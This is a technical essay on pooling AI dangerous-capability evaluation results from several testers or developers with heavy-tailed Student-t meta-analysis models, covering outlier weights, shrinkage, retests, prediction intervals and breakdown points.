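Under the Student-t model, the discordant report moves the pooled estimate by 0.3 points instead of 4.1. Giving the report a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as raising its standard error from 3 points to about 13. Nobody had to decide in advance that the seventh tester was wrong, or choose a cutoff for excluding reports.

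### Estimating the spread as well

So far the scale has been fixed at 3, which assumes that τ is zero. In practice the analyst usually has to estimate τ too, and the Student-t distribution can enter a random-effects model in more than one way. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues describe a model that applies it to the true values, θ_i, and keeps chance error normal. The combined distribution of a report then has no simple formula, so fitting the model requires numerical integration. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, instead apply the same g to both the real differences and the chance error. Each report y_i then follows a Student-t distribution with centre μ and squared scale s_i² + τ², and the weight formula applies exactly, with d_i = (y_i − μ)/√(s_i² + τ²).

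Their algorithm adds a step that updates τ². When all the standard errors are equal, that step leads to the same answer as

τ² = (1/n) Σ w_i(y_i − μ)² − s²

with τ² set to zero if the result is negative. For the seven reports with ν = 4, this gives a pooled estimate of 43.1% and a τ of about 2.2, compared with 10.6 in the normal model and zero without the discordant report. The discordant report's share of the weight rises a little, to 1.2%, because the larger scale makes it seem closer. If we treat τ as known, the 95% interval for μ runs from roughly 40 to 46%. The τ of 2.2 is strictly a scale, not a standard deviation. With four degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 3.1 points.

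A report with about 1% of the weight can still raise τ from zero to 2.2 because τ depends on squared distances. The 15% report is 28 points from the centre, so its squared distance is about 791. Even after multiplication by the report's weight of 0.08, this accounts for two-thirds of the sum in the formula. A small weight therefore limits a report's effect on the centre much more than its effect on the spread.

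The intervals call for some caution because the usual large-sample approximations work less well with heavy tails and few measurements. When Cowan simulated averaging two measurements, intervals that should have contained the true value 68.3% of the time contained it 63.1% of the time when the standard errors were uncertain by 50%, and 56.4% when they were uncertain by 100%. The approximations work better with seven reports than with two, but an interval that ignores the uncertainty in τ is still likely to be too narrow.

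Analysts can also use the weights to flag discordant reports. Wang and colleagues derive a critical value from the distribution that the weights should have if the model is right. For ν = 4 and a 5% significance level, it is 0.43, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.8 scale units. The 15% report's weight is far below that value, and the other six weights are far above it. This cutoff would also flag about one sound report in twenty, so a flag is a better reason to check how the tester ran the test than to delete the result.

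### Reports with understated standard errors

The Student-t model deals well with a report that is both very wrong and overconfident. A report's total weight is w/s², which we can rewrite as

w/s² = (ν + 1)/(νs² + (y − μ)²)

when τ is zero. If the report is far from μ, the squared distance dominates the denominator and the stated standard error hardly matters. Suppose again that the tester who reported 15% states a standard error of 1 point. The pooled estimate stays at 43.2%, whereas weighting by 1/s² alone brought it down to 26.4%. A developer can't gain influence for a wildly discordant result just by running more questions.

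A Student-t model gives little protection against an overconfident report that is close to the others. If the tester who reported 47% states a standard error of 1 point while all the other parties state 3, the pooled estimate rises from 43.2% to 44.9%. The stated standard error still has a large effect on the report's weight because 47% is an ordinary result in this group. An estimated τ above zero would reduce the effect by making the report's scale larger than 1 point, but τ may be estimated as zero if the reports agree well.

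Very small standard errors also create a computational problem. When the 15% report has a standard error of 1, the likelihood has a second, far lower peak near 16%. An algorithm started at 15% will converge to that peak, producing a pooled estimate that gives almost no weight to six of the seven reports. The second peak doesn't exist when all the standard errors are 3. Starting from the median avoids it in this example, and trying several starting points is a sensible precaution in general.

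### Why a moderate error does more harm than a gross one

The derivative that led to the weighted average also shows how strongly each report pulls on μ. In scale units, the pull of a report at distance d is

pull = (ν + 1)d/(ν + d²)

In the normal model the pull is simply d, so it grows without limit. In the Student-t model it is the distance multiplied by a weight that shrinks with distance. For small d, the distance grows faster than the weight shrinks, so the pull increases. For large d, the weight shrinks faster and the pull dies away. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

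(ν + 1)(ν − d²)/(ν + d²)² = 0, so d = √ν

With ν = 4, the pull peaks at 2 scale units from the centre, which is 6 percentage points in the example. The pull there is 1.25, compared with 2 in the normal model. At 4 scale units it falls to 1, the same as at 1 scale unit. In general, reports at distances of d and ν/d scale units have equal pull. The 15% report, 28 points from the centre, has about the same pull as a report only 1.3 points away.

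The table shows how far the pooled estimate falls below 43.5% when only the seventh report changes and the scale stays at 3.

| Seventh report (%) | Fall in the normal model (points) | Fall in the Student-t model, ν = 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 37.5 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 33 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 2.64 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 4.07 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 6.21 | 0.19 |

The seventh report lowers the estimate most, by 0.69 points, when its value is about 36.8%. A developer who wanted to lower the pooled estimate would therefore do better to report 37% than 15%. If the seventh report is 40.5%, the Student-t estimate falls slightly more than the mean does, because the model gives a little less weight to the reports of 40% and 47% and a little more to those near the centre.

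This behaviour is reasonable, because a report 6 points from the rest, with a standard error of 3, could easily be sound, and ignoring it would throw away good information. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) describes such values as lying in a grey zone, where some influence reflects real uncertainty about whether they are outliers. But this behaviour also means that the method protects least against errors of moderate size. If a tester allows too few attempts and the score drops six or seven points as a result, the report will look like slightly bad luck. The Student-t model is much better at handling larger errors, such as when a tester forgets to give the AI model its tools.

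### Conflict resolution

The numerical example illustrates conflict resolution, a theory statisticians have developed since the 1960s to describe what a Bayesian analysis concludes when its sources of information disagree. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and to Dennis Lindley, who suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make conclusions less sensitive to outliers. In 1973 Philip Dawid proved conditions under which an analysis completely rejects an outlier as the outlier moves away from the other data. Anthony O'Hagan gave alternative, easier-to-check conditions in 1979. Both results concern the centre of a distribution, not its spread.

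A Student-t model reduces the weight of a discordant report because, under its heavy tails, a very distant report provides little evidence for one value of μ over another. Under a normal distribution with a fixed scale, that evidence becomes overwhelming as the report moves away. The 15% report, with a standard error of 3, is about 6,900 times as likely if μ = 40 as if μ = 43. Six other reports near 43% can only partly offset this, so the normal model's estimate falls between them and the 15% report. Under a Student-t distribution with ν = 4 and the same scale, the 15% report is only 1.7 times as likely if μ = 40 as if μ = 43. As the report moves further out, this ratio approaches 1, so in the limit the report gives no information about μ.

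O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of this work and argue that a compromise is unrealistic when it conflicts with the sources it combines, as the normal model's 39.4% does. In a heavy-tailed model, one source typically determines the estimate and the other has little or no influence.

The tails of the error distributions determine which reports a Student-t model rejects. O'Hagan described these tails with a quantity called credence, which for a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom is ν + 1, the power at which the density falls in the tails. When reports agree, their credences add. With ν = 4, six agreeing reports have a combined credence of 30 and the discordant one has 5, so the model rejects the discordant one. The rejection doesn't depend on which report is right. If six testers had used the same weak prompt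 and the seventh had elicited the AI's capabilities properly, the Student-t model would reject the seventh report just as firmly.

Rejection is less complete when the scale is unknown. Andrade and O'Hagan proved that an outlier always keeps some influence on a scale parameter under distributions of this kind. For the Student-t, the contribution of a very distant report to the likelihood becomes proportional to

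σ^ν

This expression contains neither the report's value nor μ, but it increases with the scale. With ν = 4, doubling the scale multiplies the distant report's contribution by 16. It also roughly halves the density of each other report that lies near the centre, so six such reports together contribute a factor of about 1/64. Doubling the scale therefore still lowers the likelihood, but only to about a quarter of its value, instead of the 1/64 that the six reports would give alone. Gagnon calls this partial robustness, because the report's distance no longer affects the result but its presence still does. Error distributions with tails heavier than any Student-t can remove this remaining effect.

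We can measure this trace in the example by letting the seventh report fall without limit, ignoring that a success rate can't be negative. In the normal model, μ and τ would both diverge. In the Student-t model with ν = 4, μ returns to 43.5 and τ approaches about 2.6. Without the seventh report, τ would be zero, so the trace is an increase of about 2.6 in τ.

Gagnon and Hayashi (2022), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, measured the trace an outlier leaves when a straight line is fitted to 20 simulated data points. They compared the uncertainty in the slope when one point had moved infinitely far away with the uncertainty when that point was absent. With the outlier included, the standard deviation of the slope rose from 0.038 to 0.045, or about 18%, when ν was 4, and from 0.040 to 0.072, or 80%, when ν was 10. Heavier tails (smaller ν) therefore leave a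 smaller trace, and they also let the model tolerate a larger share of bad reports.

These theorems apply to simpler models than most analysts use. Gagnon's 2025 proof covers a regression with one unknown scale and a standard choice of prior distributions. The seven-report example is close to that case because its standard errors are all equal, although its scale can't fall below 3. Real meta-analyses have unequal standard errors, and sometimes several levels of variation. O'Hagan and Pericchi noted in 2012 that the theory didn't begin to cover the complex models routinely used in practical Bayesian work. Later work has extended it to regression, but the basic argument about tails is better supported than any exact guarantee for a complicated analysis.

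### The cost when no report is wrong

When every report is sound, the Student-t model is less precise than the normal model because it gives slightly too little weight to good reports that happen to fall far from the centre. Gagnon and Hayashi calculated the loss for large samples with normal errors. When ν is 4, the variance of the estimate is about 10% larger than under the normal model and the standard error about 5% larger, which is roughly the effect of losing one report in eleven. For the six agreeing reports in the example, the standard error rises from 1.22 to 1.29 points and the estimate stays at 43.5%.

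This is a small drawback compared with the damage that a single discordant report can do, and it may be even smaller with real data. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to 16 trials of intravenous magnesium, in which earlier analysts had found no outliers, and got results similar to those of the normal model. Their algorithm estimates ν from the data, so when there are no outliers, ν can rise until the model is almost normal.

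A handful of developers' reports is too few to estimate the degrees of freedom, ν, reliably. For the seven reports, the likelihood is highest when ν is about 1.3, but it is not much lower at 4. The choice has little effect on the pooled estimate as long as ν is small. With the scale fixed at 3, the estimate is 43.4% for ν = 1, 43.2% for ν = 4 and 42.9% for ν = 10, compared with 39.4% for the normal model. Gagnon and Hayashi suggest that values around 4 are generally suitable. The analyst would do better to fix ν near 4 and then check that the conclusion still holds at 2 and 10.

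Cowan adds that the analyst should judge how uncertain the standard errors are from how the experimenters estimated them, and shouldn't adopt the heavy-tailed model only after seeing a poor fit. This matters for dangerous-capability results because an analyst may suspect a particular developer of exaggerating. An analyst who adopts the model only when an unwelcome report appears is in effect choosing which reports to discount, and the intervals will no longer have their stated coverage.

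## Does a discordant report show a faulty measurement or a real difference?

In the previous example, seven parties tested one AI model, so a result far from the others almost certainly came from how that party ran the test. Suppose instead that seven developers each run a shared hacking test on their own model. Six report about 43% and the seventh reports 80%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The seventh developer may have run a faulty test, for example by leaving the answers in a file that the model could read, or it may have built a far more capable model.

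A Student-t model gives the 80% result little weight in the pooled estimate, whether the result reflects a faulty measurement or a real difference. The conclusion about the seventh model depends on which part of the random-effects model has the heavy tail.

### Three places for the heavy tail

Each report is the sum of a true value and an error, y_i = θ_i + e_i. When both parts are normal, the best estimate of one developer's true value lies between its report and μ:

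estimate of θ_i = μ + λ_i(y_i − μ), where λ_i = τ²/(τ² + s_i²)

Statisticians call this pull towards μ shrinkage. Suppose, for simplicity, that we know μ is 43% and τ is 3 points. Then λ is 0.5, and the normal model's estimate of the seventh developer's true value is 61.5%, halfway between its report and μ.

One way to add a heavy tail is to put it in the true values:

e_i is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s_i

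θ_i is Student-t with centre μ, scale τ and ν degrees of freedom

Lee and Thompson (2008), in *Flexible parametric models for random-effects distributions*, applied models of this kind, including skewed versions, to meta-analyses and to variation between health professionals. In the two-step construction of the Student-t, each true value has variance τ²/g_i, where g_i is a hidden number. A report far from μ implies a small g_i, which makes λ_i = (τ²/g_i)/(τ²/g_i + s_i²) close to 1 and keeps the estimate near the report. With ν = 4, the seventh model's estimate is 78.8%. The analysis treats the seventh model as really different because a normal chance error of 37 points is practically impossible at this standard error, while an unusual true value is only rare.

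Baker and Jackson (2015) explain that analysts usually assume true values are normally distributed because, if a true value depends on the sum of several unknown variables, the central limit theorem makes it roughly normal. That reasoning fails if one factor outweighs all the others, as a new training method might at one AI company.

*Robust Shrinkage Estimation of Effect Sizes for Bayesian Meta-Analysis Models* (Kim, 2023) shows how much this choice can matter with real data. Kim reanalysed 26 studies of school and college programmes that use writing to help students learn. One study reported an effect of 1.46 standard deviations, against an average of about 0.24. The normal model shrank that study's effect to 0.72, while a Student-t model shrank it to 1.14 with three degrees of freedom and 0.84 with seven. Kim suggests that the programme may have worked unusually well because it was more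 intensive and had better instructors. However, the model assumed normal measurement errors, so the analysis could hardly have led to any other conclusion about the study.

The heavy tail can instead go in the errors:

e_i is Student-t with centre 0, scale s_i and ν degrees of freedom

θ_i is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ

If the measurement error has the heavy tail, as in Cowan's treatment of uncertain standard errors, g_i divides the error variance, so λ_i = τ²/(τ² + s_i²/g_i). A small g_i brings λ_i close to 0, and the estimate for the seventh model falls to 44.2%. This amounts to treating the report as faulty and assuming that the model is much like the others.

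Wang and colleagues apply one hidden weight to both parts in their model, tMeta:

given g_i, θ_i is normal with mean μ and variance τ²/g_i

given g_i, e_i is normal with mean 0 and variance s_i²/g_i

g_i divides both variances, so it cancels out of λ_i. The equations in Wang and colleagues' preprint show that each study's own estimate therefore shrinks exactly as in the normal model, to 61.5% in this example. The hidden weight still affects the uncertainty, multiplying the variance of the estimate by about (ν + d²)/(ν + 1), where d is the report's distance from μ in units of √(s_i² + τ²). That factor is 16 here, so the interval is about five times as wide as the normal model's once we allow for the heavier tails.

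| Place of the heavy tail | Estimate for the seventh model (%) | 95% interval (%) | Probability that its true value exceeds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal model) | 61.5 | 57 to 66 | below 0.01% |
| True values | 78.8 | 73 to 85 | over 99% |
| Measurement errors | 44.2 | 38 to 50 | below 0.01% |
| Both, with one shared weight | 61.5 | 40 to 83 | 18% |

The normal model gives the worst answer because its narrow interval for the true value, 57% to 66%, fits neither a faulty test nor a much stronger model. tMeta gives the same estimate, but its interval is wide enough to include both possibilities. If we estimate τ from the seven reports instead of fixing it at 3, tMeta gives a τ of about 2.3 and an estimate of 57% for the seventh model.

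In the model with Student-t true values, the errors within studies are normally distributed, so the extreme variation that produces outliers must lie between studies. Wang and colleagues write the opposite, that outliers in this model come solely from extreme variation within studies.

### Why one report per developer cannot settle it

The analyst sees only the sum of θ_i and e_i. In the example, τ and the standard error are both 3, so the first two heavy-tailed models add the same two distributions, a normal and a Student-t, and differ only in which one represents the error. They predict the same pattern of reports and give the same μ, so no test of fit could distinguish them, but their estimates for the seventh developer are almost 35 points apart.

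Unequal standard errors would provide weak evidence about which explanation is right. If the errors have heavy tails, the largest discrepancies should come mostly from developers with large standard errors, whereas any developer could have an unusually capable model. An analyst would need many discordant reports to see this pattern, and seven developers won't produce enough.

In *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers*, Gumedze and Jackson (2011) add an extra variance for one suspect study. They describe it in one place as an inflated random-effect variance, which would mean a real difference, and in another as a shift in the error variance. Their equations fit both descriptions. They warn that the data determine this extra variance only weakly, because only one study provides information about it. They recommend the method for finding outliers and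 checking conclusions, not for the main analysis.

A model represents this uncertainty better if it gives the true values and the errors separate Student-t distributions, each with its own hidden weight. With ν = 4 and both scales at 3, the probability distribution for the seventh developer's true value has two equal peaks, near 44% and 79%. The midpoint, 61.5%, is about one-fourteenth as probable as either peak, so publishing it as the estimate would be misleading. The peaks are equal because the two scales are equal. Assuming a larger scale for the true values (τ) would favour a real difference, and assuming a larger error scale would favour a faulty measurement.

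The analyst needs other information to tell whether the measurement is faulty or the difference is real. They should look at how much computing power the seventh model used, how it does on related tests and whether its logs show a shortcut.

### What an independent retest adds

A second measurement of the seventh model can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an outside evaluator runs the same test with its own set-up, also with a standard error of 3 points. In the model with separate weights, a retest result of 77% moves the estimate to about 78% and raises the probability that the true value exceeds 70% from 46% to 99%. A result of 46% moves the estimate to about 45% and lowers that probability to 0.04%. Even a hundred more reports from other developers would leave the question open, because they contain no information about this model's measurement error.

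A mathematical result from 1967, Kotlarski's lemma, makes the general point. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) states it for two measurements of the same quantity:

X₁ = M + U₁ and X₂ = M + U₂

Suppose M, U₁ and U₂ are independent and U₁ averages zero. Then, under a technical condition on the distributions' Fourier transforms, the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ determines the distributions of all three. If M is the true value and U₁ and U₂ are the developer's and retester's errors, enough pairs of results would show which distribution has the heavy tail. The condition rules out quantities confined to a finite range, such as raw test scores, but log-odds have no such limits. The paper also describes a later version of the lemma with a weaker condition.

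Independence is the harder requirement for AI developers to meet, because a retester may share the developer's errors. Selective publication also breaks the lemma's argument. *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) points out that selected measurements, such as the highest, depend on each other even if the original errors were independent. The paper develops another way to recover the distributions in such cases, but a developer can avoid the selection problem by publishing all its runs.

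Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalyse the 1970 batting averages of 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats to predict the rest of his season. Roberto Clemente began with 0.400, the highest average in the group. He then hit 0.346, compared with predictions of 0.290 from the normal model and 0.314 from a model that gives the true averages a Cauchy distribution (a Student-t with ν = 1).

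The heavy-tailed model was closer for Clemente, but the other early leaders show why it's risky to take a high result at face value.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Normal prediction | Cauchy prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.314 | 0.346 |
| Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Howard | 0.356 | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.282 | 0.222 |

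All four players did worse later. The Cauchy model was more accurate for two of them and less accurate for the other two. Across all 18 players it reduced the mean squared error by only 5%. Two standard measures of model fit slightly favoured the normal models, so an analyst relying on them would have chosen the model with the least accurate estimate for Clemente. Batting averages also have chance errors of known size, and nobody suspected the scoring was faulty, whereas an AI test may be faulty because its answers were left in a file the model could read. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often a discordant AI report is faulty.

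### The high report may be the true warning

Down-weighting is risky in safety work because the one high report may be correct. An attacker will pick the most capable model, so the average matters less here than it does when a hospital gives one drug to thousands of patients.

The pooled estimate is designed to change little in response to such a report. With ν = 4 and τ estimated from the data, adding the seventh developer's 80% to the six other reports raises μ only from 43.5% to 43.8%. A reader who sees only μ therefore can't tell that one developer reported 80%.

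In a well-known case from medicine, the discordant study deserved attention. Among 16 trials of intravenous magnesium after heart attacks, one large trial contradicted an earlier meta-analysis. When Gumedze and Jackson tested each trial in turn, the large trial showed the strongest signs of being an outlier, though the evidence was very weak. An analyst who automatically discounted the most discordant trial would have discounted this one.

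Using the highest report instead would be a poor solution. Even if all seven models were equally capable, the highest report would be about 4 points too high on average by chance alone, and memorised questions or loopholes could add much more.

A better response is to publish each developer's estimate beside μ. This keeps the seventh model visible and addresses Kim's question of how large the largest true effect might be. In Kim's simulations, modeling the true values with a Student-t distribution gave less biased estimates for outlying studies, with smaller squared errors, while average performance across all studies was similar to the normal model's. But the estimate for the seventh model in our example could be 44% or 79%, depending on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. An analyst who publishes only one of these figures has decided whether to believe the report without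 saying so. Both belong in the table, along with any reason for preferring one.

### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval for μ describes how well we know the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true value for a new developer's model would probably fall, so it's closer to what a safety team needs to know. In the normal model with k reports, a common form is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

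where SE is the standard error of μ and t is the 97.5% point of a Student-t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

In *Meta-analysis Using Flexible Random-effects Distribution Models*, Noma, Nagashima and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 23 trials comparing spinal manipulation with recommended treatments for chronic low back pain, with pain measured on a scale from 0 to 100. In the normal model, the average difference in pain was −3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −8.0 to 1.7. The prediction interval was much wider, from −25.6 to 19.3. When they replaced the normal distribution with the skewed one that fitted best, the prediction interval became −32.2 to 6.8. Changing the assumed shape therefore removed most of the positive range, in which manipulation does worse than the recommended treatments.

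The choice of distribution shape matters even more for the seven developers. A normal model fitted to 40, 42, 43, 44, 45, 47 and 80% gives a μ of 48.7%, a τ of 13.6 points and a prediction interval from 11 to 86%, which includes 80% but is too wide to be of much use. If the true values instead follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, and μ and τ are fixed at 43% and 3 points, the interval is only 35 to 51%. Under that model, a new developer would have about one chance in 8,000 of reaching 80%, which is hard to believe if the 80% already reported by one of the seven is real.

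With the same μ and τ but ν = 1, the prediction interval widens to 5–81%. The choice of ν hardly affects the pooled estimate but almost completely determines the prediction interval. Seven reports are too few to determine ν, so an analyst should show intervals for several values. A symmetric distribution also implies that exceptionally weak models are as common as exceptionally strong ones, and there is no reason to expect that of AI developers.

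Prediction intervals are therefore a necessary supplement to μ, but they only partly meet the objection. They can show that results vary widely around the average, but not whether the 80% result belongs in that spread. A model with heavy-tailed errors would attribute that result to measurement error, and its prediction interval would exclude it.

### Low weights, retests and unequal costs

A low weight can also prompt a closer look at the report. Gumedze and Jackson warn that excluding trials because of their findings is a source of bias. Instead of excluding a dangerous-capability report, the analyst would read the model's logs and ask an outside evaluator to retest the model.

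With a 5% cutoff, seven sound reports would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time, which is manageable. Missed warnings are a bigger worry. When τ and the standard error are both 3, tMeta's cutoff is about 12 points, so a model with a true score of 52% could easily go unflagged. A separate rule that triggers a retest whenever any report crosses a danger threshold would cover such cases, provided the threshold doesn't depend on other developers' reports.

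Someone also has to decide what to do before the retest is finished. Suppose a model with a true score above 70% would need extra safeguards. If F is the cost of adding them needlessly and M is the cost of leaving them off a dangerous model, adding them costs less on average when

P(θ > 70%) > F/(F + M)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 5%. The seventh model should then get the safeguards under the model with heavy-tailed true values, under tMeta (18%) and under the model with separate weights (46%). Only the normal model and the one with heavy-tailed errors give a probability below 5%, and both assume from the start that a true value of 80% is practically impossible. A later retest result of 46% would justify removing the safeguards, because it would lower the probability to 0.04%.

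The costs can also enter the estimate itself. Pericchi and Perez multiply the usual squared error by a factor w(θ) that grows as the true value moves away from the average. The best estimate is then

E[w(θ)θ | data]/E[w(θ) | data]

where E stands for the average over the remaining uncertainty. They prove that, with a suitable w, normal true values lead to exactly the same estimate as Cauchy true values with ordinary squared error. An estimate near 80% could therefore reflect either a belief that exceptional models are fairly common or a judgement that missing one would be very costly.

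Readers need to know whether a discordant report shows a faulty measurement or a real difference, so it's better to estimate the probability of each first and then consider how much each kind of error matters. The weights that Pericchi and Perez use are also symmetric, so errors about exceptionally weak players count as much as errors about exceptionally strong ones. In AI safety, missing an exceptionally dangerous model matters much more than missing an exceptionally harmless one.

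Stating M and F explicitly doesn't make the decision automatic. Nobody has a reliable figure for M when the harm is a pandemic or a failed power grid. If M is 10,000 times F, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and even the 46% retest result would not justify removing the safeguards. Strict rules could also give developers more reason to withhold high scores.

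## How many biased reports can the pooled estimate tolerate?

In the earlier examples, a Student-t model with ν = 4 gave almost no weight to one discordant report out of seven. If two or three of the seven are wrong, the same model can give an estimate little better than the ordinary average.

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of arbitrarily wrong reports that can move it arbitrarily far. A single bad report can move the mean that far, however many good ones there are, but the median moves that far only if at least half of the reports are bad. No method that treats all reports alike has a higher breakdown point than the median, because if half of the reports are near 15% and half are near 43%, there is no way to tell from the numbers which half is wrong.

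### Estimating the scale

Suppose that n reports have equal standard errors and that the analyst estimates the scale σ together with μ. (Estimating τ comes to the same thing, because σ² = s² + τ².) Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

−n ln σ − ((ν+1)/2) Σ ln(1 + d_i²/ν), where d_i = (y_i − μ)/σ

Setting its derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

Σ (ν+1)d_i²/(ν + d_i²) = n

A report at the centre adds nothing to this sum. A very distant report adds almost ν + 1, and no report can add more. Now let m reports move far away while σ stays moderate. Together they add nearly m(ν+1), and the other reports add a little, so the sum can equal n only if

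m < n/(ν+1)

If m(ν+1) is larger than n, the equation can hold only if d_i is smaller for the distant reports, so σ must grow in proportion to their distance. The reports are then no longer distant relative to σ, so their weights rise again and μ moves towards them.

Each wild report needs more than ν sound ones to offset it. The table shows the largest number of wild reports that the model tolerates.

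| ν | Of 5 reports | Of 7 reports | Of 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ν = 4, the pooled estimate can tolerate two wildly biased reports only if there are at least 11 reports in total. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores covered only eight developers.

Wang and colleagues give the same figure, 1/(ν+1), as an upper bound on tMeta's breakdown point. They take it from a theorem about Student-t estimates of q quantities at once. Dümbgen and Tyler proved in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals* that the breakdown point is exactly 1/(q+ν) when ν, the degrees of freedom, is a whole number and the sound data follow a smooth distribution. A single pooled estimate has q = 1, which gives 1/(ν+1). The theorem assumes one common scale, whereas developers' standard errors differ, but this doesn't change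 the result because those differences become negligible as τ grows without limit.

A smaller ν therefore lets the estimate tolerate more biased reports, but makes it less precise when the reports are sound. *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators* (He, Simpson and Wang) found that, in regression, the Cauchy distribution, which has ν = 1, attains the highest possible breakdown point of one half. In large samples with normal errors and an estimated scale, the variance of the estimate is larger than under the normal model by about two-thirds when ν is 1 and about a tenth when ν is 4. With seven sound reports, choosing ν = 1 loses nearly three reports' worth of information.

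### Past the limit

Breakdown is a worst case, and the damage just past the limit can be modest. Suppose that m of the n reports agree on one value and the rest agree on another, with a gap between them much larger than the standard errors. Solving the equations for μ and σ together puts μ at this distance from the larger group:

gap × (m(ν+1)/n − 1)/(ν − 1)

This holds when ν is above 1 and m lies between n/(ν+1) and n/2. As ν grows, the distance approaches gap × m/n, which is how far the ordinary mean moves. With seven reports and ν = 4, two wild reports move the estimate by one-seventh of the gap, as far as one wild report moves the mean. Three move it by 38% of the gap, against 43% for the mean, so the heavy tails offer hardly any protection against three.

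The table's entry for one bad report out of five is a borderline case. If the other four are 42, 43, 44 and 45%, and the fifth falls without limit, σ also grows without limit, but only as the square root of the fifth report's distance from the others. The pooled estimate settles about 0.65 points below the other four's mean of 43.5%. An analyst would see a sensible estimate with an implausibly wide spread.

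Errors in opposite directions do less harm to the centre. If one of the seven reports is far too low and another is equally far too high, μ does not move, although σ still grows to about a third of their distance from μ. Models with even heavier tails than the Student-t can tolerate a majority of bad reports split this way. For one such family, Desgagné (2015) proved in *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* that the sound reports need only outnumber the larger of the low group and the high group. With three sound reports, the estimate could then tolerate two that are far too low and two that are far too high.

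Gagnon tested the limit by simulation, fitting a line to 20 points with ν = 10, which gives a breakdown point of 1/11. When two points moved away together, which is 1/10 of the data and just above the breakdown point, the slope no longer recovered as it had with a single outlier. When three moved, the slope rose much as it did in the normal model.

### Fixing the scale, or limiting it in advance

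Holding the scale fixed raises the breakdown point to one half for any ν. With the scale fixed at s, leaving a report at distance D from μ lowers the log-likelihood by

((ν+1)/2) × ln(1 + D²/(νs²))

When D is very large, this loss is nearly the same for every distant report, so the likelihood is highest when μ is far from as few reports as possible, which places it near the larger group. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) gives the general result for estimators in which a report's pull fades with distance while its loss grows without limit. The Student-t with a known scale is one of these. The pooled estimate can then tolerate three wildly biased reports out of seven, or four out of ten.

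To fix the scale, the analyst has to choose τ before looking at the reports. Setting τ to zero assumes that all the true values are equal. That may be reasonable when several parties test the same model, but it is much less reasonable when each developer tests its own. If τ is too small, the interval will be too narrow and real differences will look like errors.

A prior distribution for the scale is a compromise between fixing it and leaving it free. For a common choice, an inverse-gamma prior on σ² with shape parameter a, Gagnon gives a refined condition that we can write as

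(n − m) + 2a > νm

The prior counts as 2a extra sound reports. With seven reports and ν = 4, 2a must exceed 3 to tolerate two wild reports and 8 to tolerate three. A prior worth more than eight reports carries more information than the seven actual reports, so the analyst would need good evidence for it, such as the spread found in earlier rounds of the same test. The condition comes from regression with a single unknown scale, so it is only a rough guide for a meta-analysis.

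The damage is also limited because no developer can report a score below 0%. If five reports lie near 43.5% and two are 0%, the Student-t model with ν = 4 and an estimated scale gives about 37.3%, while the mean is 31.1%. Log-odds have no such bound, but extreme scores have large standard errors on that scale. With the half-answer correction, a score of zero on a 100-question test has log-odds of −5.3 with a standard error of 1.4. That is only 3.6 of those standard errors from a score of 43.5%, so even a score of zero has limited influence.

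### Three low reports against four

Suppose that seven parties test the same AI model, and three of them use the same faulty software. Those three report 14, 15 and 16%, while the other four report 42, 43, 44 and 45%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The pooled estimate depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the statistical model.

| Model | Pooled estimate μ (%) | Spread τ (points) |
|---|---|---|
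| Normal | 31.3 | 15.0 |
| Student-t, ν = 4, τ estimated | 32.6 | 13.5 |
| Student-t, ν = 4, τ fixed at 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Student-t, ν = 1, τ estimated | 43.2 | 0 |

With ν = 4 and a free scale, the model treats all seven results as ordinary draws from one very wide distribution. Its estimate of 32.6% is at least 9 points from every report. No report looks like an outlier, since even the report of 14% is only about 1.3 scale units from the centre.

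Estimating ν from the data makes things worse here. Wang and colleagues expect their algorithm to arrive at a small ν when there are outliers, and it would do so for a single stray report. But these seven reports form two tight groups with no tails, so the likelihood is highest when ν is infinite, which gives the normal model and an estimate of 31.3%. An analyst worried about coordinated errors should therefore fix ν at a low value.

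Fixing the scale at 3 keeps the estimate near the majority of reports, but it also gives the likelihood two peaks, one at 42.4% and one at 17.0%. The majority's peak is higher by 7.3 on the log scale, so the data are about 1,500 times as likely at 42.4% as at 17.0%. As in the earlier example with two peaks, the reweighting algorithm can still settle on the lower peak, at 17.0%, and it does so from any starting value below about 26.3%.

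Software that returns a single answer may not show that it has stopped at the lower peak. The curvature of the likelihood there implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the program would print a plausible-looking interval of roughly 13 to 21%. Starting from the median, 42%, again avoids the lower peak, but it is safer to start from each of the seven reports in turn, compare the likelihoods, and publish both peaks if there are two.

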